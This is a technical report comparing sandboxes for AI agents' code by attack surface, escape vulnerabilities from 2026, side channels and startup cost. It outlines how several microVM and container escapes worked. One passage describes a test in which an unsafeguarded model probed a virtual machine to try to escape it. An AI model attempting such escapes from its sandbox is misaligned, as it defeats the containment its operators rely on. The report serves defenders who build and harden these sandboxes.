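### How the developers responded

The Wasmtime developers had already formally verified the rules by which Cranelift turns WebAssembly into machine instructions, meaning that a program had checked a mathematical proof that the rules met their specification. Version 32 then introduced the critical flaw, and nobody updated the mathematical model to match. When the developers later updated it, the verifier flagged the bug that the AI tools had found. They now plan to run the verification on every change to those rules.

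Wasmtime's developers also fuzzed it continuously, but not on Arm processors, because the fuzzing service they used had no Arm machines. They don't know whether fuzzing would have caught the Arm flaws. They had fuzzed the passing of text between components only with valid text, and three of the flaws involved invalid text or the code that handled it. They intend to test more invalid programs and to require AI-based searches for flaws before giving any new feature their highest level of support.

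The AI tools found nothing new after the second week. That is encouraging, but the search focused on the most sensitive code, and better tools may still find more.

Wasmtime has further protections to limit the damage from remaining bugs. By default, it places a 2 GB guard region before each linear memory. If a compiler bug made the processor treat a 32-bit offset as signed, the offset could be as low as −2³¹ bytes, but the access would still hit the guard region. Wasmtime also erases a module's memory after use where it can.

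WASI's sandboxing is stronger than the process isolation of a typical operating system, according to its security page. That is reasonable as a comparison of what a program can reach by default, but the critical Cranelift flaw exposed the host process's memory, including any other modules and secrets in it. If those had been in a separate process, the memory isolation that the kernel and processor enforce would have protected them. An operator can combine the two by running Wasmtime in a process that holds no secrets and has few permissions, under a seccomp filter or in a container, so that code that breaks out of WebAssembly still has to break out of the process.

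### V8 isolates

Cloudflare runs code in a related kind of sandbox called an *isolate*, which is an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. One process can contain many isolates. Cloudflare's Workers service has used them since the service launched eight years ago. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta, March 2026) announced the open beta of Dynamic Workers, which create a new isolate for code that an agent has just written.

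Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise Alice's messages in a chat room. The operator can block the agent's code from accessing the internet and give it an object that represents the room. The code uses the object to fetch the room's history, then selects Alice's messages and returns them. As with WebAssembly imports, the code can use only what the operator passed in. In Cloudflare's example, the object also has a method for posting messages, so an operator who wants the agent only to read messages would have to leave that method out.

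| | WebAssembly module | JavaScript in a V8 isolate |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent provides | a compiled module | ordinary source code |
| Data | an array of bytes, with numbers as pointers | objects, which code can reach only through references |
| Access to the outside | imported functions | objects and functions passed in |
| What must work correctly | the compiler, the runtime and the host functions | the same, for a more complicated language |

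JavaScript code can't turn a number into a pointer, so it avoids the memory bugs that Lehmann and colleagues found in compiled C. But a JavaScript engine is harder to secure. A JavaScript variable can hold a number at one moment and an object the next, so V8 compiles fast code based on assumptions about types, and mistakes in those assumptions can corrupt memory. JavaScript also has no equivalent of WebAssembly's simple validation and soundness theorem. V8 can also run WebAssembly modules, and Cloudflare supports them but says short pieces of JavaScript load and run much faster.

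Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. The admission is more credible because they have a product to sell. Chrome responded by keeping websites in separate processes. Cloudflare often runs a Dynamic Worker in the same thread as the code that created it, and relies on other layers of protection. It adds a second sandbox, separates customers it considers risky, scans code for malicious patterns and restricts access to memory with a processor feature called memory protection keys. It also installs V8 security fixes within hours. A company that embeds V8 in its own server has to supply comparable protection itself.

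## How much attack surface is left, and how were microVMs escaped in 2026?

All of these boundaries let the agent's code reach some of the host's code. One way to compare them is to count that reachable code, but the available counts measure different things: kinds of system call, emulated devices, lines of trusted code, and lines of the host's kernel that run.

### Calls, devices and lines of code

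System calls are the easiest to count. The figures for gVisor and Firecracker below are the ones Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded in May 2026.

| Boundary | Kinds of host system call allowed | Program that makes them | Kinds of emulated device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | nearly all | the agent's own code | none |
| Container with Docker's default filter | more than 250 | the agent's own code | none |
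| gVisor | 84 | the Sentry | none |
| Firecracker | 55 | the VMM | nine |
| WebAssembly | depends on the host process | the runtime | none |

The third column matters more than the second. An attacker in a container can make every system call on the list directly, but one in gVisor or Firecracker must first take over the Sentry or the VMM. A WebAssembly module that escapes through a compiler bug can make any system call that the process running it is allowed to make, which is nearly all of them unless the operator has added a filter.

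The table leaves out one route into the host's kernel that only virtual machines have. When a guest exits to the host, the processor enters KVM without a system call, so a system-call filter can't block it. Counting system calls therefore slightly understates the attack surface of microVMs.

Firecracker emulates nine kinds of device, and a microVM with only a disk uses a few of them. QEMU emulates more than 40. The difference in code size is larger still. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker about 50,000. E2B, which runs agents' code in Firecracker, gives a later figure for QEMU of nearly 2 million lines of C. These totals exaggerate the difference in attack surface, because much of QEMU's code emulates processors and devices that a given virtual machine never uses.

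A small VMM can still have serious flaws. In *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE describes one in the code that attaches Firecracker's devices through PCI. Someone with root in the guest could make Firecracker write outside the intended area of its own memory, which could crash the VMM. Running code on the host also required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. The flaw affected only users who had turned on PCI, which is off by default and which most users don't need. It was present in versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and version 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1.

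Extra hardware enlarges the attack surface of containers too. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that attacks on the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, could reach the host.

### Host-kernel code that actually runs

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) recorded which lines of the host's Linux kernel ran during small test programs that exercised the processor, memory, network and files. They ran the programs directly on the host, in Linux containers (made with the LXC runtime), in gVisor and in Firecracker. The table gives the approximate number of lines, out of about 806,000 in the kernel, that ran in at least one of the tests.

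| Setting | Lines that ran | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the host | 63,000 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,000 | 9.6% |
| LXC container | 91,000 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 91,000 | 11.3% |

gVisor and Firecracker are both designed to keep programs away from the host's kernel, yet both made the kernel run more code than the same programs did with no sandbox. With Firecracker, the kernel ran only about 15% less code than with containers. gVisor and the containers ran largely the same kernel code, but differed in how often they ran it.

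This is largely because a second kernel duplicates more of the host kernel's work than it removes. The host kernel still opens and reads files for gVisor, and for a microVM it schedules the virtual processors, allocates memory, reads the disk image and handles network packets. The host kernel also runs code that an unsandboxed program never needs, such as KVM or the code for namespaces.

But running more host code does not necessarily expose more of it to attack, because the study counted every line that ran, regardless of who chose its input. A program in a container chooses the path, flags and buffer address that the host's file system code receives, and can try thousands of odd combinations. A microVM guest controls little more than the disk position and the amount of data when the same code runs.

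The test programs also behaved like ordinary software, whereas an attacker looks for code that ordinary programs rarely use, such as the cryptographic interface behind Copy Fail. Tests of files and networks probably didn't use that interface, so it would have added little or nothing to the container's total, even though a container could reach it until Docker changed its filter. The container's 91,000 lines are therefore a minimum, and an attacker can reach many more. Firecracker's total is also a minimum, but an attacker in the guest can try to add to it only through the exits and the virtual devices.

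An operator would rather know how much of the host's kernel an attacker's code can reach with input it controls, but that is much harder to measure because it depends on paths nobody has thought of yet. The study's exact figures are also out of date, since Linux, gVisor and Firecracker have all changed since 2020. The study is still useful as a warning that the host's kernel does a lot of work for every kind of sandbox, including those with their own kernel.

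The argument about input is weakest for network traffic, because a guest with a network card composes whole packets that the host's kernel has to process. The most widely reported microVM escape of 2026 used this path.

### Vercel's sandbox and its challenge

Vercel (2026), a cloud company that hosts websites and applications, says it runs agents' code on bare-metal machines rented from AWS, so its service does not depend on nested virtualization. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM, and the customer's code runs in a container inside it.

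The container is for developers' convenience. Vercel counts only the microVM as the security boundary, and assumes that the code inside is fully hostile and already controls the guest kernel. A firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and can add credentials to them, so the credentials never enter the microVM.

On 18 August 2026, Vercel gave security researchers two weeks to break this boundary. It offered up to $1 million in total and up to $50,000 per report, with the top amount reserved for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Researchers could attack the microVM, try to reach or crash another customer's sandbox, or try to get past the firewall. Vercel did not pay for container escapes that reached only the guest kernel. It also required a live demonstration, so a flaw found only by reading code did not qualify.

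The challenge is better evidence than most company statements about security because it targeted the production service, its rules defined an escape in advance, and participants had a good reason to find one. However, it could show only what outsiders found in two weeks.

The challenge turned up a real, previously unknown flaw outside KVM, although Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said on 3 October that the flaw was in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a report that the reward was $50,000.

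### PwnEscape

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), in the host kernel's IPv4 code.

A packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that lets the receiver detect damage. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that a guest may leave this calculation to the host and state where in the packet the result belongs. The host's kernel used that position without checking it against the packet's IPv4 header, so it could write the checksum over part of a header it had already read and then act on the altered header.

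The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) separates what Yibelo showed on Vercel's service from what he showed on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's:

| Result | Vercel's production sandboxes | Yibelo's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | yes | yes |
| Crashing the host and every sandbox on it | no | yes |
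| Running code as root on the host | no | yes |

The leak on the production service returned about 32 bytes of host memory per packet, for as long as the guest kept sending. Leaking a megabyte takes about 31,000 packets, which a computer can send quickly. Vercel said that none of the participants had demonstrated access to customer data, such as files or secrets. The leak is still serious because the host handles every customer's traffic and adds the credentials that Vercel keeps out of the microVMs.

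Yibelo said that he had not taken over any company's production machines. In November, pwn.ai followed up with a demonstration that used the flaw to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host, as OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reports. The iTnews headline, *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, is fair, but the laboratory result in October had already included Firecracker machines. The follow-up added public detail but did not extend the takeover to a production service.

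None of Firecracker's own protections applied, because the damage happened in the host's kernel. Firecracker's Rust code handled the packet without a memory error. The jailer and the seccomp filter confine the Firecracker process, but the attacker didn't need to control that process to send a packet through the virtual network card. pwn.ai found no misconfiguration by Vercel and considered the service better hardened than is usual in the industry.

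The flaw's age is less reassuring. AlmaLinux traces it to two kernel additions in 2008 and 2010, and says every kernel it had ever shipped contained the flaw. Agache and colleagues relied on Linux for network traffic partly because its components are well tested. But eighteen years of heavy use tested this code on ordinary traffic, which contains no deliberately false checksum positions.

The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. An attacker must already control a guest on the host, so nobody could exploit the flaw by sending packets across the internet. Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which makes the kernel check at five places that the checksum's position lies outside the IPv4 header. The Hacker News notes that he called the fix "a defence in depth measure" and that it is deliberately partial, with a fuller check belonging where packets enter the kernel. AlmaLinux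 had corrected kernels ready for testing on 16 October, a day after the disclosure. There was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

A guest without a network card could not have sent the packet. An agent that only needs to edit files and run tests can do without one and send its results over vsock instead. A firewall is a weaker precaution here, since Vercel had one on the host and the leak still worked.

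### Were containers exposed to the same code?

A container has no network code of its own, so all its traffic goes through the host's IPv4 code, including the flawed part. A program in a container could have triggered the flaw only if the false checksum position could also reach that code.

One of the two additions AlmaLinux names concerns packet sockets, which let a program compose packets itself. A program in a container needs the capability `CAP_NET_RAW` to open one. Docker grants this capability by default, and the hardened command shown earlier removes it. OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (2026) says attackers could adapt the exploit to other kinds of isolation that use the ordinary Linux network code, and its headline includes containers. That inference is reasonable given where the flaw was, but all the published demonstrations targeted virtual machines.

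gVisor should have fared better. The Sentry has its own network code and, as gVisor describes it, uses the host's network only to carry packets in and out. An attacker would probably have had to take over the Sentry first. This follows from the design, though, and not from a test.

Containers had their own network flaw a few months earlier, which attackers did exploit. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), published on 1 July, describes CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's IPv6 code. A user inside a container could become root on the host, and SELinux did not prevent it. Smith's *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August and gave federal agencies three days to act.

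In May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that reliably gave ordinary users root on most Linux distributions released since 2017. Microsoft confirmed attacks the next day. ShivamNayak11's *Dirty Frag* describes a test by declaw.ai, a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents. The company ran the exploit in a microVM with a deliberately unpatched kernel, and the exploit did not escape to the host. The company had an interest in that result, but we would expect it, because Dirty Frag changes the kernel's page cache and a guest kernel has its own.

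A guest kernel prevents attackers from using most kernel flaws to escape. PwnEscape belongs to a smaller group of flaws, in code that the host's kernel runs for the guest.

### Reading a host's memory through KVM

The year's other major escape exploited a flaw in KVM itself. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security read about 127 GB of a server's memory from inside a virtual machine he had rented from DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' virtual machines.

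KVM controls a second memory map for each guest, which the processor finds through a pointer. When a particular reset stopped a nested guest, KVM did not restore the outer virtual machine's pointer, which was left pointing to memory the kernel had already released. After the kernel reused that memory, the processor could treat guest-controlled data as the map. A guest that can write its own second map can give itself access to any page of the host's memory. The fix makes KVM reset this state every time.

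The escape worked only on AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on, because the faulty code exists only in KVM's support for nesting on AMD. The attacker also needed root in a guest, which any customer who rents a virtual machine has. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed were unaffected because they had not enabled nesting on AMD.

As with PwnEscape, the researchers were more cautious on other people's machines than on their own. They mapped DigitalOcean's memory as read-only, and tested writing by changing 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory on their own AMD server, which had no other customers on it. DigitalOcean confirmed the flaw on its hosts, treated it as critical and patched its machines while they ran. In a preliminary assessment, Red Hat rated the flaw moderate, at 5.6 out of 10, and expected nothing worse than a crash. The kernel team gave it 8.8. The higher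 score is easier to defend because the demonstration read 127 GB of memory.

The faulty code came from a 2022 security fix for a different flaw in nested virtualization. According to the researchers, the developers who wrote the fix overlooked this pointer. The mistake stayed in the kernel for almost four years.

### What "its own kernel" guarantees

Several other flaws also let guests reach the host in 2026. VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* covers one on Arm processors. Zapscape, according to The Hacker News, had an extra condition on Intel hosts, which had to offer the rented machine two different formats of memory map. AMD hosts had no such condition. Together with the flaw in Firecracker's PCI code, that makes six:

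| Flaw | Became public | Where it lay | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | April | Firecracker's PCI code | PCI, and more to run code on the host |
| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | June | KVM on Arm | an Arm host |
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | July | KVM's shadow page tables | nested virtualization |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | August | KVM's shadow page tables | nested virtualization |
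| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | October | the host's IPv4 code | a virtual network card |
| CVE-2026-99312 | November | KVM's nesting code for AMD | an AMD host and nested virtualization |

All six flaws were in the code beneath the guest kernel, so a perfect guest kernel would have prevented none of them. A microVM's security boundary also depends on that code, so vendors' usual description of it, "a separate kernel", is incomplete.

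A microVM on an Intel or AMD host with nesting turned off, no PCI and no network card would not have met the conditions in the last column for any of the six. Operators can make all these choices today, and only going without a network card is much of a limitation. Containers don't offer a comparable set of options, because many container escapes begin in the kernel's file, socket and memory code, which ordinary programs need.

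The record of real attacks also favours microVMs. Attackers used CVE-2026-53362 and Dirty Frag within weeks or days, whereas nobody has reported an attack with PwnEscape or CVE-2026-99312. This evidence is limited because no guidance exists for detecting past use of CVE-2026-99312, so operators might have missed a successful attack. Containers are also far more common, which makes them a more rewarding target.

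### Side channels

All the flaws so far are software bugs that developers can fix. A side channel can exist without such a bug, because programs on the same machine share the processor and one program's activity changes how fast another runs.

The *cache*, a small, fast memory near the processor's cores, is the usual example. Reading a value from the cache takes a few nanoseconds, while reading it from main memory takes about a hundred. A program that times its own reads can tell whether another program has recently used the same part of the cache. If what the other program reads depends on a secret key, the timings reveal something about the key.

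In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which made the problem much worse. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. But any data it read in the meantime has already changed the cache, so a program may be able to infer the contents of memory even when the check correctly denies it access.

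The four approaches differ in how much lies between the agent's code and somebody else's secrets:

| Approach | What the two sides share | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Container, gVisor or operating-system sandbox | the processor and the host's kernel | the kernel's countermeasures when it switches between processes |
| MicroVM | the processor and the host's kernel beneath the guests | countermeasures when the processor enters or leaves a guest |
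| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | the processor and one process's memory | protections in compiled code, and separate processes |

WebAssembly is the hardest of these approaches to protect. In the others, the processor's memory maps keep one program's data away from another's, and the kernel or hypervisor can clear some of the processor's internal buffers when it switches between programs. Two WebAssembly modules in one process share a memory map, and the runtime may switch between them thousands of times a second without clearing those buffers. The compiler must therefore add instructions that keep memory accesses in bounds even while the processor is executing instructions speculatively. Wasmtime does this by default. While an isolate's code is computing, Cloudflare also stops the clock that the code can read, which makes operations harder to time. Running customers' code in separate processes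 gives stronger protection but is slower and uses more memory.

A microVM does better, but its separate kernel helps little against these attacks. Many processors run two threads on one core at the same time, so there is no switch between them at which to clear the core's state. This is why experts advise against letting two threads share a core, although the recommended countermeasures did not stop every attack in tests of Firecracker. The surest remedy is to give each customer a whole machine, which few services can afford.

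How much side channels matter depends on who shares the machine. On a developer's laptop, an agent that can already read the SSH keys in the home folder has no need to infer them from the cache. In a shared service, an attacker may have rented a sandbox specifically to steal another customer's key. Even then, a side channel leaks slowly and needs careful measurement. None of the six flaws in the table was a side channel, and an attacker with a working KVM exploit can read memory much faster.

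### What it now costs to find a flaw

AI is a large part of why so many flaws came to light in 2026, and why they did so quickly. Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in the work on PwnEscape. His team's software kept theories, traces of the kernel's code and failed attempts available to the model over long sessions. People chose the direction, challenged the model's findings and tested promising ideas on real kernels. Working this way, a small firm found something that eighteen years of review had missed.

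Other researchers have had similar experiences. Trend Micro reports that every team at Pwn2Own, its hacking contest, used language models somewhere in its work. The models made the teams faster, but all of them got many false alarms when searching for flaws. False alarms matter less if the team or another program can test each one automatically.

OpenAI has automated that step with a system described in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November. Some agents look for possible flaws in the Linux kernel and others analyse them. Later stages confirm each flaw, work out whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. In one run, which used an unreleased model and cost $1.2 million, the system validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user become root. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and says the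 agents built a working exploit for each.

The average comes from one very large run with a model that outsiders can't use, and an attacker who wants a single flaw might spend much more or much less. Each of the 948 starts from an ordinary user on a Linux machine rather than from inside a container, where the seccomp filter and missing capabilities would put some of the faulty code out of reach.

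Even if only one in twenty of these flaws were usable from inside a container, that would be 47 escapes from a single run. A container's operator depends on patches arriving before somebody else repeats the search. The flaws on this list are less of a concern for a microVM's operator, because one that gives an ordinary user root in the guest still leaves the attacker inside the guest.

Escapes from virtual machines still command much higher prices. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, about 195 times OpenAI's average search cost. The two figures measure different things, since Google sets its rewards to attract people who could earn money elsewhere, but the gap suggests buyers consider such flaws rarer and more valuable. The gap may narrow, because KVM is part of the same kernel that OpenAI's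 system searched, and the system's method isn't limited to flaws exploited from an ordinary user account.

Tests in which an agent tries to escape from a virtual machine therefore go out of date quickly. Vercel's chief technology officer ran one shortly before the challenge, using an open-weight model with no safeguards. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a program to search for crashes.

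## What does each cost in startup time, memory and speed?

A *cold start* is the time from asking for a new sandbox to running the first instruction of the agent's code. Fetching and loading software usually takes most of that time, and creating the boundary takes much less.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cold start of 17.4 seconds for a container running code that uses pandas, PyTorch and NLTK, three large Python packages. The machine held no part of the container's image beforehand. Downloading and unpacking the layer with the packages took 15.0 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s link, and starting the container and importing the packages took 2.1 seconds.

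### The parts of a cold start

A cold start can have six steps. The table gives an example of each, with figures from Sivaraman and colleagues, Agache and colleagues' 2020 paper on Firecracker, and Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026), which describes an operating-system sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp. The Python startup time is a typical value.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| choose a machine | AWS Lambda | under 20 ms |
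| fetch the image | three large packages, nothing stored locally | 15.0 s |
| set up the boundary | Landlock rules and a seccomp filter | 5 ms |
| boot a guest kernel | Firecracker, including the start of the VMM | under 125 ms |
| start the interpreter | Python | tens of ms |
| import packages | pandas, PyTorch or NLTK | 1.0 to 2.8 s each |

Only virtual machines need the fourth step. An operating-system sandbox also skips the second step, because it uses software already on the developer's machine. The import times assume that Python has already translated the packages into bytecode, its internal format. Without existing bytecode, each import took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds.

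Keeping images on the machines that need them saves the most time. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that runs Amazon's sandboxes for training coding agents. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, creating a container took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

### What the published figures time

The best-known startup time for microVMs is Firecracker's 125 milliseconds. In their boot tests, Agache and colleagues measured the time from the start of the VMM process to the moment the guest kernel launched its first program, which only reported that it was running. The guest had a stripped-down kernel and no network card. Adding a network card took about 20 milliseconds more, and using Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 more. Loading Python and its packages would have added further time.

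Other published figures time different things:

| Sandbox | Time | What the clock covered | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | a complete `echo` command | its developers, 2026 |
| Docker container | about 260 ms | the same command on the same computer | Sandlock's developers, 2026 |
| CubeSandbox, a microVM | 80 ms | restoring a saved copy | Amazon, 2026 |
| container in Kubernetes | 2.2 s | request until a program inside answers | Amazon, 2026 |
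| Google's gVisor sandboxes | 200 ms or less for 90% | handing over a sandbox from a pool | Google |
| Google's Cloud Run sandboxes | 500 ms on average | starting, running and stopping | Google |

Google Cloud's two figures describe its own products. In Amazon's comparison, a microVM started 27 times as fast as a container, but most of that gap probably comes from how each was started rather than from the isolation boundary. The container went through Kubernetes, which had to admit the request, choose a machine and set up a network, while the microVM resumed from a saved copy. Docker without Kubernetes took about an eighth as long as the Kubernetes container. The advertising for microsandbox promises "a real microvm in milliseconds" but gives no number.

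Wang and Zheng also list approximate start times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and 200 milliseconds for gVisor. These values are rough guides, because Wang and Zheng tested only Sandlock, Docker and an unsandboxed process.

A WebAssembly instance needs no new process or kernel. Once the runtime has compiled a module, it creates an instance by reserving a range of addresses and filling in the module's initial data, which usually takes well under a millisecond. Compiling a large module takes much longer. At the speeds Rossberg and colleagues reported, validation alone would take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds for a 30 MB module, so services validate and compile modules in advance.

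### Starting from a snapshot

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory and state, and it lets an operator do the slow steps once:

1. The operator starts a sandbox, launches Python and imports the packages.
2. The sandbox software pauses everything and saves the memory, the processor's registers and the state of any virtual devices.
3. For each new sandbox, it maps the saved memory and continues from the point where the original stopped. Python is already running with its packages loaded.

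The new sandboxes, or *clones*, can share one copy of that memory through *copy-on-write*. When a clone tries to change a shared page, the processor raises a fault, and the host's kernel gives that clone its own copy of that page. Suppose a snapshot holds 500 MB and each of 100 clones changes 40 MB. Together they need 500 + 100 × 40 = 4,500 MB, compared with 50,000 MB for 100 separate sandboxes.

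Sivaraman and colleagues restored a container with pandas, PyTorch or NLTK already imported in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. They then restored 50 snapshots with different contents and found that the time grew steadily with size:

restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size in MB

A 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.6 seconds to restore and a 1,000 MB one about 3.4, so loading every popular package into a single snapshot would slow down every start. Predicting which packages an agent will need is also difficult. In a study of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported something new after its first turn in 31% of them. The study's system, Readie, keeps a set of small snapshots and chooses the one with the lowest expected total time for restoring it and importing whatever is missing. Readie cut startup time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same amount of storage.

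### Pools and forks

An operator can avoid most of the wait by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them and keeping them in a *pre-warmed pool*. Agache and colleagues give a rule for its average size:

spare sandboxes = sandboxes requested per second × seconds to create one

At eight requests a second, a 125-millisecond boot calls for one spare microVM. If creation took 6.2 seconds, the pool would need about 50.

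Amazon's training runs had to wait for a container in which to grade an agent's work. Keeping a pool of idle containers ready cut the wait to 0.12 seconds but raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times its earlier level, and Yan and colleagues found no clear gain in training speed. Each pooled container also works for only one image. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

*Forking* copies a running sandbox. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where many attempts may start from the same state. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes a way to fork a container by rebuilding its processes in new namespaces, sharing their unchanged memory and giving the copy its own writable view of the files. Sandlock can fork 1,000 confined worker processes in about 0.53 seconds.

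Agache and colleagues advise against sharing memory between guests because of side channels. An operator can reasonably ignore that advice when the guests are copies of one customer's agent, but should take more care when they belong to different customers.

### Random seeds and secrets in clones

A random number generator calculates its output from a starting value called a *seed*. Python's `random` module picks a seed when a program imports it, so if the operator takes the snapshot after the import, every clone will produce the same sequence.

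The problem is more serious in a microVM, because the snapshot also contains the guest kernel's random number generator, which programs use to create encryption keys and session tokens. Two clones could create the same key, and code in one might then predict a secret in the other. Containers and operating-system sandboxes avoid this part of the problem because they get random numbers from the host's kernel, which isn't cloned.

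To keep clones from producing the same random numbers, the VMM usually gives each one a new identifier through a virtual device. Recent Linux kernels then reseed their random number generator. Programs with their own generators, such as programs that use Python's `random`, must reseed them separately before the agent's code runs.

A snapshot also copies any password, token or private key in memory. The operator should therefore take the snapshot before the sandbox receives a user's data or credentials, and supply those to each clone after restoring it.

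### Suspending idle agents

An agent waiting for a person's next message uses almost no processor time but still occupies memory. *Agents are sessions, not requests* (Williams and Nardini, 2026) points out that a coding session may stay open all day but be active for only part of it. A service can save the idle agent's sandbox as a snapshot, free the memory, and restore the sandbox when a message arrives. *Google научила миллионы ИИ-агентов «засыпать» и просыпаться за 0,5 секунды* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Google's Agent Substrate 1.0 restores an agent in under half a second.

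Google tested how many agents fit on one rented machine before they became unreliable. Williams and Linde (2026), in *Do more with less*, give these results:

| Arrangement | Agents on the machine |
|---|---|
| Kata microVMs | 61 |
| gVisor | 88 |
| gVisor with a pre-warmed pool, set up for speed | 133 |
| gVisor with suspension, set up for low cost | 274 |

Switching from microVMs to gVisor increased the number of agents supported by 44%, whereas suspending idle agents more than tripled the number gVisor supported. The highest number suits only agents that can wait up to five seconds to start. Google sells the gVisor product tested. The microVMs ran inside a virtual machine, so they carried the overhead of nested virtualization and might do better on bare metal.

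Google announced Agent Compute Engine in October 2026 (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, *Agent Compute Engine deep dive*, 2026). The service runs each agent session in its own microVM, using Cloud Hypervisor. Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026) reports that it suspends idle microVMs and uses copy-on-write memory so that many agents can share one operating system template. Those two features address the overhead that put microVMs at a disadvantage in the July test. Google already runs its Gemini work agent on the service, according to EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026), but it has given customers no firm date or price. It has also published no start times or density figures (Le Fil IA, *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine*, 2026), so outsiders can't yet tell how much the design saves.

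### Speed once the code is running

Calculations run at close to full speed in containers, operating-system sandboxes, gVisor and microVMs. Their speeds differ when a program uses files or the network.

Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker's disk and network speed in 2020. The host's disks could handle over 340,000 small reads a second, but a microVM managed only about 13,000 because Firecracker processed them one at a time. A single small read took 49 microseconds longer than on the host. A microVM's network connection carried about 15 Gbit/s, compared with 44 on the host. An agent that downloads packages or runs tests would seldom reach these limits, though a busy database could. Firecracker has since added faster device options, so these figures may understate its current speed.

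Under gVisor, the slowdown depends on how many system calls a program makes. Maloney's script, which read some 400 text files, made 4,734. If going through the Sentry added 10 microseconds to each call, the script would take 0.05 seconds longer, and a large build that made ten million calls would take 100 seconds longer. The actual delay varies from call to call, but compiling, installing packages and searching large projects slow down most, while long numerical calculations hardly slow down at all.

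Sandlock's kernel rules had no measurable effect on the speed of the Redis database, while Redis ran at about 76% of its unsandboxed speed in Docker in the same test. Sandlock is slower when it has to check where each network message is going, which added about 35 microseconds to an exchange of two short messages. That delay is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

WebAssembly can slow down calculation itself, because the runtime compiles a portable format and must keep every memory access in bounds. In tests Rossberg and colleagues reported in 2018, nearly all the numerical programs took less than twice as long as native code, and seven were within 10% of it. Compilers have changed a lot since then, so an operator should time the actual program.

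### An agent that makes 200 tool calls

If a coding agent makes 200 tool calls in one session and the model takes five seconds to decide on each, the model accounts for 200 × 5 = 1,000 seconds of the session, or about 17 minutes. Five seconds is within the 0.1 to 10 seconds that Wang and Zheng give for calls to a model.

The operator can create a fresh sandbox for every call or keep one for the whole session. The table uses the start times above and an assumed 1 millisecond for WebAssembly. The last column adds 2 milliseconds per call, the median Yan and colleagues measured for sending a trivial command to a running container.

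| Approach | One start | 200 fresh sandboxes | One sandbox for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly, compiled in advance | 1 ms | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| Operating-system sandbox | 6 ms | 1.2 s | 0.4 s |
| MicroVM from a snapshot | 80 ms | 16 s | 0.5 s |
| Firecracker microVM, full boot | 125 ms | 25 s | 0.5 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 40 s | 0.6 s |
| Docker container | 260 ms | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| Container through Kubernetes | 2.2 s | 440 s | 2.6 s |

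The start times come from different machines and cover different steps, so small differences between rows mean little. With one sandbox per session, every approach adds less than 0.3% to the model's 1,000 seconds. Starting a fresh Docker container for every call adds about 5%. Doing the same through Kubernetes adds 44%, enough for a user to notice.

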